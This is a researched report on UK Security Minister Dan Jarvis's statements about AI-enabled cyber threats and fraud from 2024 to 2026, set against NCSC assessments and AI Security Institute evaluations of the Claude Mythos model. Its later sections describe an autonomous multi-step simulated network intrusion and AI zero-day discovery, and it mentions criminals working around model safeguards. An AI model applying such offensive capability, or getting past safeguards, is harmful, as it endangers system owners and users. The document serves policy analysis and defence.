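# Dan Jarvis's speeches and parliamentary statements on AI and cyber threats, 2024 to 2026

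## The Security Minister and the NCSC's assessment of AI to 2027

Dan Jarvis, the United Kingdom's Security Minister, said little about artificial intelligence in his speeches of 2024 and most of 2025. He raised it in December 2025 as a tool for fraud, and in April 2026 he made it central to his account of the cyber threat. By then the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been warning publicly for more than two years that AI would help attackers.

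### Jarvis's posts and their limits

Jarvis became Minister of State at the Home Office on 6 July 2024, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Dan Jarvis MBE MP*. From 6 September 2025 he also held a post at the Cabinet Office. He left both posts on 11 June 2026 to become Defence Secretary, and held that job until 20 July. The next day the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, reappointed him as Security Minister, again in both departments.

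*Minister of State (Minister for Security)*, the government's description of the Home Office post as Jarvis held it until June 2026, lists responsibilities including counter terrorism, threats from hostile states, organised crime and "cyber security and crime". That last category covers ransomware, the malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. The list also includes economic crime but expressly excludes fraud, so when Jarvis first spoke at any length about deepfakes (AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person), he was speaking about a crime at the edge of his brief.

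His Cabinet Office post brought him closer to national cyber policy. In July 2025 Jarvis (2025), in *National Security*, told Parliament that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster was responsible for resilience and civil contingencies. *Minister of State*, the Cabinet Office's description of the post, shows that Jarvis took on both two months later, along with cyber security and a share in coordinating national security policy. In a written answer that December, also headed *National Security*, he said the joint Home Office and Cabinet Office role was meant to improve coordination across Government. He spoke as a Cabinet Office minister when he told the Commons about his April 2026 speech, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. Since July 2026 his Cabinet Office role has covered only the coordination of national security policy, while cyber security and crime are part of his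 Home Office role.

Technology ministers have held much of the rest. Until July 2026 they worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, Feryal Clark's brief there in 2024 and 2025 covered both cyber security and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra took over the cyber brief in September 2025. In June 2025 the then Prime Minister also moved the job of protecting the state's own computers from the Cabinet Office to DSIT (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*).

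Burnham then abolished DSIT, moving cyber policy with Lloyd to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and AI policy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) pointed out that this separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time. Since then, a minister other than Jarvis has sometimes taken the lead in Parliament on AI-enabled attacks. On 12 October 2026, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Narayan (2026), set out plans in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* to strengthen the government's cyber defences with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

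A Jarvis speech that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that the Government was ignoring it, because someone else was responsible for AI for most of the period.

The NCSC is separate from these ministers. It advises public bodies and private firms, according to the House of Commons Library's briefing on cyber security, and publishes its own judgements of the threat. It also grades incidents, and reserves the label "nationally significant" for those with a substantial effect on national security, the economy or critical infrastructure.

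### How the 2027 assessment came out

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (the 2027 assessment), published on 7 May 2025, is the NCSC's fullest public judgement on AI from before Jarvis took up the subject. Pat McFadden, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and head of the Cabinet Office, announced it rather than Jarvis, at the NCSC's annual CYBERUK conference in Manchester. Cyber attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods had been widely reported in the preceding weeks.

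In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025) announced that the Government was declassifying an intelligence assessment but did not give its title. An NCSC press notice issued the same day links the announcement to the report by name. McFadden said in summary that AI would increase both the frequency and the intensity of cyber attacks, which is close to the NCSC's first key judgement but omits its "almost certainly". McFadden also credited the Home Secretary and the Security Minister with work on cyber crime, including a consultation on ransomware. This roughly matched the division of work in May 2025, when the Cabinet Office spoke about AI and Jarvis's department dealt with ransomware.

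The 2027 assessment is only a few pages long. The NCSC considered how AI helps people break into computer systems, and left out other threats that AI makes possible, such as influence operations. The assessment therefore contains much that is relevant to what Jarvis said about hacking, but little that is relevant to his later remarks on deepfake fraud.

### What "likely" means

UK intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probability. The government explains in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) that analysts prefer words to figures because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. A probability yardstick assigns a range to each of seven phrases so that readers interpret them the same way. The table shows where the NCSC's main judgements for the period to 2027 fall on that scale.

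| Phrase | Probability | What the NCSC judged |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | AI will go on making parts of intrusion more effective and efficient, so that threats grow in frequency and intensity. A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. AI built into UK systems, above all critical national infrastructure, gives attackers more to aim at. Poor cyber security will give capable state-linked groups and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI. Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to resilience for the coming decade. |
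| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | AI-enabled tools will give a wider range of state and non-state attackers the means to break in. The most significant development will be AI that helps to find and exploit vulnerabilities. |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | There will be technical surprise. |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or do not change. |
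| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | Attackers will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks. |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | (no judgement at this level) |
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence. |

Most of these come from the NCSC's list of key judgements. The ones on vulnerability research, technical surprise, full automation and universal access come from the rest of the text. (Critical national infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without, such as energy, water, health and transport.)

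Two of the phrases are easy to misread. In everyday speech, "unlikely" is often a polite way of saying no, but on the yardstick it means something like one chance in three or four. The NCSC therefore did not rule out fully automated attacks by 2027, and its assessment would not be badly wrong if some appeared. "Realistic possibility" is even easier to misread. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski asked quiz participants to put numbers on a set of such phrases, and this one produced the widest spread of answers. The NCSC uses it to mean a little less than an even chance. In the judgement about critical systems, it applies only if defenders fall behind or stand still.

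The official guidance describes a second scale, on which analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound its basis is and how fast the subject is changing. The NCSC published no such ratings with the 2027 assessment, so outside readers can see the odds it gave but not how easily new evidence might change them. This omission matters because the NCSC itself expected surprises in the field.

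### Who gains, and how

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The code that uses it is an exploit, and the update that removes it is a patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The NCSC treated known vulnerabilities and zero-days separately because AI helps different people with each.

AI helps a wide range of attackers exploit known flaws. Once a software maker discloses a vulnerability, attackers can look for machines that have not yet been patched. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation was already down to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It judged it highly likely that this would increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly to poorly secured operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes.

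The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would improve the discovery and use of zero-days, but only for skilled groups able to adapt AI models to the purpose or build their own. It said only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. Most other attackers would rely on commercial and open-source models.

The NCSC expected less skilled attackers to benefit mainly as customers of skilled criminals, who would work on getting around the safeguards of available AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then sell the results "as a service". This would help novice criminals, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers gather information and cause disruption where they saw an opening, though they would be starting "from a low base". Wider access would therefore let many more people carry out fairly simple operations,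 but the NCSC did not predict that beginners would soon match a state.

The NCSC also expected skilled people to stay in charge of advanced attacks, making the decisions themselves and automating parts of the work, such as finding vulnerabilities or rewriting malware quickly enough to escape detection. It called this human-machine teaming and thought it highly likely to make attacks harder to spot and stop, unless defenders had effective AI of their own. Most of the growth in harm would come from using familiar methods faster and at larger scale, and few methods would be new.

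### The forerunner of January 2024

The 2027 assessment says little about phishing, the use of deceptive messages or websites to trick people into handing over passwords, data or money. It treats phishing as a form of "social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving something away. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* covers phishing in more detail and was published in January 2024, six months before Jarvis took office. The NCSC said generative AI could already write convincing lures without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that used to be among the best clues to a fake. It also warned that people would struggle to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine, whatever their level of knowledge.

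That earlier assessment graded how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. It gave the top grade, "significant uplift", only once, to the least skilled group for phishing and related tricks, from a low base. The same group would see moderate uplift in writing malware and exploits, also from a low base, and none in moving through a network after breaking in. The NCSC said better phishing would likely add to the ransomware threat, because criminals often get their first foothold that way.

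In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC thought AI would help attackers mainly with social engineering, and that work on vulnerabilities and exploits would still depend on human experts in the near term. In its May 2025 assessment, it expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted work on vulnerabilities. The first assessment also rested on an explicit assumption, absent from the second, that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the forecast period. The NCSC noted that such a breakthrough could have significant implications for zero-days.

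The NCSC raised the same concern about patching in both assessments. In 2024 it wrote that the time between the release of a security update and attacks on machines without it was already shrinking. In 2025 it put that time at days.

### Why the same technology helps both sides

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in those days. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the NCSC. Call the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability that an organisation has not yet patched its exposure window. If the patch comes out on the day of disclosure, then

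exposure window = day the organisation installs the patch − day an attack is ready

with a window of zero if the patch goes in first.

Suppose an organisation takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers need 5 days to build a working attack. The window for attack is 9 days. If an AI system cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the organisation carries on as before, the window grows to 13 days. If the organisation also uses AI to find the affected machines and test the patch, and so installs it within 2 days, the window falls to 1 day.

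The last figure is lower than the first, so the organisation is safer than it was before either side had AI. Both sides became faster, but the organisation cut 12 days from its work and the attackers cut 4, because the organisation had more time to save. Attackers who already need only a day have little to gain from more speed against known flaws, so the remaining risk depends almost entirely on how fast the defender moves.

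The same figures show how the NCSC's predicted divide could arise. Two organisations can run the same software and face the same attackers, yet one is exposed for 1 day and the other for 13. The NCSC expected AI to help system owners and software developers as well as attackers, but gave only a remote chance that all of them would have it by 2027. It therefore considered a divide almost certain, with a large proportion of systems on the more vulnerable side.

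The arithmetic understates the risk in one respect, because it counts only from the day a patch appears. Attackers exploit a zero-day before a patch exists, so even an organisation that installs every update within an hour is exposed until someone finds the flaw and writes a fix. Protection then depends on defenders finding the flaw before attackers do, and the most important defenders are the software's developers.

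## July 2024 to December 2025: ransomware first, then AI-enabled fraud

In his first speeches as Security Minister, Jarvis talked about AI as a British industry and a way to save police time. In September 2024, he told an audience of security companies that the UK ranked third for private investment in AI, behind the United States and China, and accounted for about half of Europe's total (Jarvis, 2024, *International Security Expo 2024*). His one example of AI at work was Riven, a tool that blacks out personal details in case files before police send them to prosecutors. He said more than half of UK police forces used it, and that it did in minutes a job that would take staff hours or days. The speech promoted exports and did not mention cyber attacks, so little can be inferred from its lack of any warning about AI.

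A month later he spoke about cyber threats directly, at Predict, a London conference hosted by the security company Recorded Future. The Record's *UK 'considering all options' to tackle cyberthreats, says government minister* (2024) quotes the speech at length. Jarvis called ransomware the most acute threat to the largest number of British organisations. He accused the Kremlin of tolerating criminal hackers as long as their crimes served its interests, and described China as the more complex long-term challenge. The article may have left things out, but it doesn't mention AI, so AI was evidently not a main theme. Nine months earlier the NCSC had warned that AI-written phishing would likely add to the ransomware threat, so Jarvis could have used published material to link AI to ransomware.

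In June 2025, before Jarvis had raised AI-written phishing in a speech, an MP asked whether the Home Office had discussed with the technology department how to tackle AI scams that arrive as phishing emails. Jarvis (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a new Fraud Strategy would cover AI-enabled fraud. He added that the Home Office was working with the technology department on AI threats, and with the AI Security Institute on evaluating the risks of advanced systems. He named no measure against phishing emails, but the answer shows that his department was treating AI fraud as a problem six months before he spoke about it to an audience.

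### The attacks of 2025

Jarvis spoke mostly about attacks on well-known companies that autumn. Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods had suffered attacks in the spring, and Jaguar Land Rover followed. Between early September and late October he gave five speeches that touched on cyber security, and he did not describe AI as a threat in any of them.

In *Working with partners to tackle cyber crime and fraud*, Jarvis told guests of the City of London Police's governing board on 9 September that fraud made up 44% of all offences in the Crime Survey for England and Wales. He said a fifth of UK businesses had been victims of cyber crime in the previous year. He credited Lord Hanson as the lead minister for fraud and promised the new strategy, but did not mention AI.

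Nine days later, in *Empowering the next generation of cyber experts*, a speech at Sheffield Hallam University, Jarvis did bring up AI, as a defence. He praised CyberMATI, a project at the university that the Government had funded the year before, which uses AI to detect phishing and other malicious websites. He gave no figures for how well it works. He also imagined a phishing campaign that tricks a local council into paying a fake invoice, and he blamed cyber threats on hostile states, ransomware gangs and other criminals. He did not describe the phishers as using AI, although the NCSC had said in January 2024 that phishing was where AI would help unskilled attackers most.

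Jarvis returned to the trade show a year after his first visit. In *International Security Expo 2025*, Jarvis (2025) listed AI among the capabilities that the industry's success was paying for and among the technologies for which small firms could seek defence funding. He mentioned a recent criminal attack on Heathrow and other European airports, but again did not mention AI in connection with it. In *Everyone has a role to play in building our national resilience*, a speech at a resilience conference later in October, he covered cyber attacks, climate change and space weather, but not AI.

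His silence on AI is hardest to explain on 14 October, when he launched the NCSC's annual review, because the NCSC had published its 2027 assessment only five months earlier. In *Minister calls on business leaders to act now against cyber risks*, Jarvis (2025) said that everyday technology "can be used against us" and that people needed to understand "tomorrow's technological threats", but he did not name AI as one of them. He said company boards had neglected ordinary cyber security, and gave the example of Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service. A 2024 attack on Synnovis led to the postponement of 11,000 appointments and procedures and cost the company an estimated £32 million. The Government had written that day to the chief executives of the 350 largest companies on the London stock market, asking them to take the threat seriously.

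### What the incident counts measure

At the same launch Jarvis said that the most serious incidents had more than doubled in a year, from 89 to over 200. Jarvis (2026), in *Cybercrime*, told MPs the following January that the NCSC had recorded 62 nationally significant incidents in the 12 months to August 2023, 89 in 2024 and 204 in 2025. The count rose by about 44% in the first year and 129% in the second. He said that attacks were "increasing in scale and impact" but did not explain why.

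Press accounts of the NCSC's review do not support attributing the year's increase of 115 serious incidents to AI, although the two rose together. Officials said the trend reflected attackers' growing sophistication and persistence, according to The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that the NCSC linked a substantial portion of the 429 incidents it handled to advanced groups, some state-backed and some criminal. The review does cover AI, and HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* lists its use as a weapon alongside state hackers and ransomware as features of the current threat, but this does not show that AI caused the increase.

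The counts of nationally significant incidents cannot show how much AI contributed, because an incident qualifies by the harm it does, whatever method the attackers used. A criminal who persuades a help desk to reset a password and one who uses AI to write an exploit would each add one to the total if they did the same damage. To measure AI's contribution, the NCSC would have to record how attackers got in and what tools they used, and attackers seldom leave clear evidence of their tools.

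### The Arup call

Jarvis first presented AI as a danger in a speech on 3 December 2025, at a Financial Times conference in the City of London. In *Keynote address to FT Cyber Resilience Summit 2025*, Jarvis (2025) retold a story that the newspaper had broken the year before. Fraudsters invited an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, to an emergency video meeting where everyone else was an AI-generated imitation. A deepfake of the chief financial officer asked for 15 transfers, worth $25 million in all, to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, and the employee made them.

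The fraudsters faked the faces and voices of colleagues to convince one person at Arup who had the power to make payments, and they did not need to break into the company's computers. The case therefore falls outside the 2027 assessment and is closer to the social engineering that the NCSC had described in January 2024. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers through a separate channel might have helped Arup, but faster patching would not have.

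After Arup, Jarvis turned to the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which he compared to hundreds of masked criminals smashing up car dealerships across the country. He said the Bank of England believed the attack had contributed to a fall in economic output in September. Of the five cases he described that day, he mentioned AI only in connection with Arup, the only deepfake fraud, and did not say it played any part in the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover or the three retailers.

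The Arup fraud was also unusual. City of London Police (2026), the national lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, or about £10,000 per report. Arup lost roughly £20 million at 2024 exchange rates, about twice the total reported for 2025–26.

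Investment fraud was the most common kind of AI fraud in those reports, and it often used a fake video of a public figure recommending a scheme. Criminals can make such a video once and show it to anyone on social media, whereas the Arup fraudsters had to imitate particular people to deceive a single victim. The Arup case shows how much criminals can steal with one well-prepared deepfake, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so.

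The trade association UK Finance counted more than 4 million fraud cases and almost £1.3 billion in losses across the UK in 2025 (Tennant, 2026, *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*). The £9.6 million in the police figures for AI is less than 1% of those losses, though the two sources cover slightly different periods and areas. The true share is probably higher, because the police figure depends on victims noticing that AI was used. Someone taken in by a good fake may never find out, and the recipient of a well-written phishing email cannot tell whether a language model wrote it. Tennant attributes the growth of fraud in large part to AI, but these totals do not separate AI from other causes. The fivefold rise in police reports is better evidence of a trend, though victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI.

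That day Jarvis announced results from a defence against ordinary scams, which he did not present as AI. Through a service called Share and Defend, the NCSC passes data about online scams and early-stage attacks to internet providers, which then block them for their customers. He said that the NCSC and BT, the telecoms company, had stopped almost a billion attempts to reach fraudulent websites "in less than a year". The next day he told the Commons that it had taken "just six months", according to Hansard's *National Infrastructure* (2025). Both can be true, but six months implies more than 5 million blocked attempts a day, while almost a year would imply not much more than half that. The figure counts blocked attempts to open a page, and many of the people blocked would not have lost money.

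### What the Fraud Strategy said about AI

In March 2026 the Home Office published the strategy that Jarvis had promised in June 2025, with a foreword by the Home Secretary and Lord Hanson. *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) answers the MP's question about phishing more fully than Jarvis had. It says that phishing is likely organised criminals' most common method in cyber attacks on people and businesses, and that they use large language models to make messages more convincing and to send more of them. It also describes criminals using deepfakes and cloned voices, and says they are probably tailoring these tools to particular victims and types of fraud, which matches the Arup case. The passages on criminals' use of AI do not estimate how much fraud depends on it, although the Home Office puts the total cost of fraud at £14.4 billion for 2023–24.

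The Home Office planned to work with the City of London Police and the National Crime Agency to test an AI tool that would check websites for signs of fraud and help investigators get them taken down. It was leading work on a framework for detecting deepfakes, including false documents and synthetic audio, and in January 2026 the Government hosted a detection challenge with support from Microsoft. Banks and phone companies already used AI to block scam texts and stop suspicious payments.

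One of the less novel measures, having the NCSC keep promoting passkeys, may matter more. A passkey replaces a password and cannot be captured by phishing, so it protects an account even if the message is persuasive and nobody spots that AI wrote it. Passkeys would not have prevented the Arup fraud, in which the employee made the payments willingly, nor would they stop someone from sending money to a fake investment scheme. Against such schemes, the strategy relies more on detection, public education and checks by banks.

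### The Computer Misuse Act

In the speech about Arup, Jarvis also discussed the legal risk that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates for independent researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems so that the owners can fix them before criminals find them. This problem is closer to the NCSC's main concern about AI. CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026) reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told MPs that the Act treats unauthorised access as an offence even when the purpose is defensive. CyberUp campaigns for a legal defence for such work, with tight safeguards.

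Labour had proposed a public-interest defence while in opposition. At Predict in October 2024, Jarvis said only that reviewing the Act was among the options open to the Government. By December 2025, he was saying that the Government was "looking at a legal change" to create a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. He said such people helped to protect the country from "unknown vulnerabilities". He did not link the proposal to the NCSC's May 2025 judgement that AI's most significant effect would highly likely be on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

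In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had discussed changing the Act so that security professionals could make fuller use of AI tools. In a two-sentence reply, *Cybersecurity*, Jarvis (2026) wrote that the review was continuing and that the Home Office would give an update "in due course". He mentioned neither AI nor the statutory defence. Later that month MPs withdrew two proposed additions to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have forced ministers to review the Act. The CyberUp Campaign reported that they did so after ministers gave assurances about the Government's direction.

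The Government committed itself to updating the Act in the King's Speech of May 2026, as part of National Security Bill. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that it had not yet published a draft. A week later, people briefed on the plans described a much narrower defence than campaigners wanted, in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*:

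- It would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw.
- It would apply only to British nationals with a particular professional accreditation. About 300 people held one, or 0.4% of the workforce.
- Those people would have to carry out the tests themselves and could not direct others to do so.

The last condition raises a difficulty for AI. Security companies increasingly use AI agents that autonomously search for vulnerabilities and test them, and the proposals did not settle whether an agent's work would count as its user's. The duty to stop would also be a problem, because system owners usually want proof that a flaw is real before they act, and checking matters more when a tool turns up many possible flaws.

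The Government feared that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The fear has some merit where software acts with little supervision, because a hacker could claim that an agent was doing research. Industry groups answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble prosecuting cyber criminals as a result. These groups have an interest in reform, but they can reasonably ask the Home Office to explain why Britain would fare worse.

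By July 2026 the defence that Jarvis had suggested was still not law. Ministers expected to change the Act through the forthcoming National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. The Record had reported in May that they would probably introduce the bill later in the year.

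## January to June 2026: AI becomes the central threat

Jarvis answered questions on cyber security in Parliament in January and March 2026 and did not describe AI as a threat in any of his replies. On 22 January he mentioned AI only as something to teach, under a £187 million programme to bring digital skills into classrooms (Hansard, *Cyber-crime*, 2026). On 5 March he told MPs about sanctions on Chinese technology companies and arrests over an attack on Transport for London (Hansard, *Cyber-threats*, 2026). He also answered a question about Iranian hackers that day, again without mentioning AI (Hansard, *Cyber-security*, 2026).

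His longest appearance was on 26 January, before the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked him why the Government's plan to secure public sector computers would succeed where earlier efforts had failed. Jarvis spoke first about the revenue and jobs of the British security industry, then about the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and about ransomware, which he had discussed with G7 allies. Kidron put her questions about AI, which concerned Britain's control over its own technology, to Darren Jones, the senior Cabinet Office minister beside Jarvis. Committee members complained several times that nobody had come from DSIT, which was still responsible for AI policy.

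### Mythos and the letter to businesses

On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. The company gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before other people had similar tools.

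Eight days later Jarvis and Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They said that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was "now shifting" as AI models became able to find weaknesses and write code to exploit them. They reported that the AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

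They also said the Institute believed that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. That would raise annual growth from a little under threefold to eightfold. The ministers did not say which measure of capability was doubling. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* later described the Institute's measure as the time horizon for reliable autonomous cyber operations, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete dependably. By then the reported doubling time was about five months, or a little over fivefold growth a year.

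Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same test results in milder terms. It wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April that the Institute had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, though it too called this a clear escalation. The Institute's summary gives some support to both descriptions, because it reported "continued improvement" on isolated tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks.

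Despite their alarm, Kendall and Jarvis did not ask businesses to do anything new. They wanted boards to discuss cyber risk, and companies to obtain Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certificate for basic protections) and join the NCSC's free Early Warning service. They wrote that the same measures protect against both AI-driven and traditional attacks. This fits the NCSC's expectation that AI would mostly speed up familiar methods.

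### The written answer and the speech

On 21 April Jarvis replied to an MP who had asked for the Home Office's view of criminals' increasing use of AI in cyber attacks. He attributed his main points to the NCSC and dated them to May 2025, but did not name its assessment of the threat to 2027. He also kept the assessment's probability terms, which a reader who knew the yardstick could convert into rough odds. He said attackers were "almost certainly" using AI already, and it was "highly likely" that criminals would use it more by 2027.

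He left out the judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and the remark that novices would benefit "from a low base". Both were directly relevant to the question, which was about what criminals can do.

In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given the next day at the NCSC's conference in Glasgow, Jarvis (2026) made three claims about AI in consecutive sentences. The table shows each claim beside the closest judgement in the NCSC report.

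| Jarvis, April 2026 | NCSC, May 2025, for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI "is lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries" | AI tools will highly likely give a wider range of attackers the means to break in. |
| AI "is automating attacks" | Skilled attackers will almost certainly go on experimenting with automating parts of an attack. Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely. |
| AI is "finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team can patch them" | AI will almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers. If defences lag, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable. |

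The NCSC made forecasts and gave their probabilities, whereas Jarvis described the present without hedging or citing a source. Nobody expects a minister to give probabilities in a conference speech, and the assessment was almost a year old by then. But changing "will" to "is" amounts to saying that the forecasts have come true, which needs its own evidence, and the only evidence about AI he offered was Mythos.

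A UK Government press release for the speech went further, saying without a source that hostile states and criminals were "increasingly deploying automated AI systems" to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The same sentence reported that nationally significant incidents had doubled, which could lead readers to connect the two, but the incident counts don't measure AI's role.

### Lowering the barrier to entry

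The largest study of ordinary criminals available in April 2026 mostly contradicts the first claim. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. It found little evidence that criminals were using AI to make up for a lack of skill. Most of those who used it to write code were already skilled, and they used it much as legitimate programmers do, to check for errors and look things up.

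Their explanation is that the barrier was already low. Criminals have long sold each other ready-made tools, and later whole services, so a beginner can buy or copy something that works. An AI coding assistant is only worth using if it is better than that, and beginners found that it wasn't. Hughes and colleagues also found that the safeguards on commercial models had a real effect. AI made more difference in running networks of fake accounts, writing approach emails and carrying out romance scams and other social fraud.

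The study covers the criminal underground but not state hackers or serious organised crime, and the posts it examines predate Mythos. Even so, its findings fit poorly with the ministers' statement a few weeks later that serious attacks no longer depended as much on rare expertise.

Some barriers to carrying out ransomware attacks have nothing to do with expertise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a risk-modelling study, reports experts' views on how AI might change these attacks. Some said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate, someone who carries out attacks with a gang's software, is getting the gang to accept you. One gang, LockBit, asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers might do without a gang and reuse old ransomware code, and that AI could save existing affiliates a lot of technical work.

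Jarvis's claim is better supported for fraud. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), professionals who deal with abuse on online platforms said that scams had become easier, faster and cheaper to carry out and needed less skill.

The best evidence for his claim about hacking came from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The barrier to hacking had fallen for those engineers, but criminals did not have the model, so in April this was a warning about what they could do once they had something similar.

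A forecast published the following month, *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), suggests how that might happen. It predicts that few small criminals will become advanced hackers, but that many will buy services that someone more skilled has built AI into. The NCSC had expected much the same in 2025.

### Automating attacks

Jarvis told his audience that the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos but did not give the results, which are the best evidence for his second claim. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

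These tasks test single skills, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The Institute therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the designers grouped the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write.

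Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But even one success shows that an AI system can carry out a long attack from start to finish without human help, at least on a weak network.

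The network was deliberately weak, with no defenders watching it and none of the defensive software that companies often run. Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms elsewhere. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended business systems once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

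The cost of such an attack would not deter a ransomware gang. Anthropic charged approved users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used the whole token budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. If three in ten attempts succeeded, each completed attack would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. In April, criminals' main obstacles were access to a model this capable and the target's defences.

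The NCSC had judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Mythos had now completed a fully automated attack in a laboratory, though the network was undefended and so arguably not an advanced target. A month later, Shah (2026) reported further progress in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

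None of this evidence shows how often criminals were automating attacks when Jarvis spoke. He was describing what attackers were doing, while tests measure what a model can do when someone directs it. Expert Insights later reported that Google had disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. That is evidence of real-world use, but of AI doing one part of an attacker's job, as the NCSC had expected.

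### Finding flaws faster than people can patch them

The third claim is the boldest, and the Mythos findings come close to supporting it literally. When Carlini and colleagues described their results on 7 April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed. The search had taken only a few weeks. One set of a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

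Anthropic hired security professionals to check the reports. Their severity rating matched Mythos's in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, and was within one level in 98%. If the remaining reports were as accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

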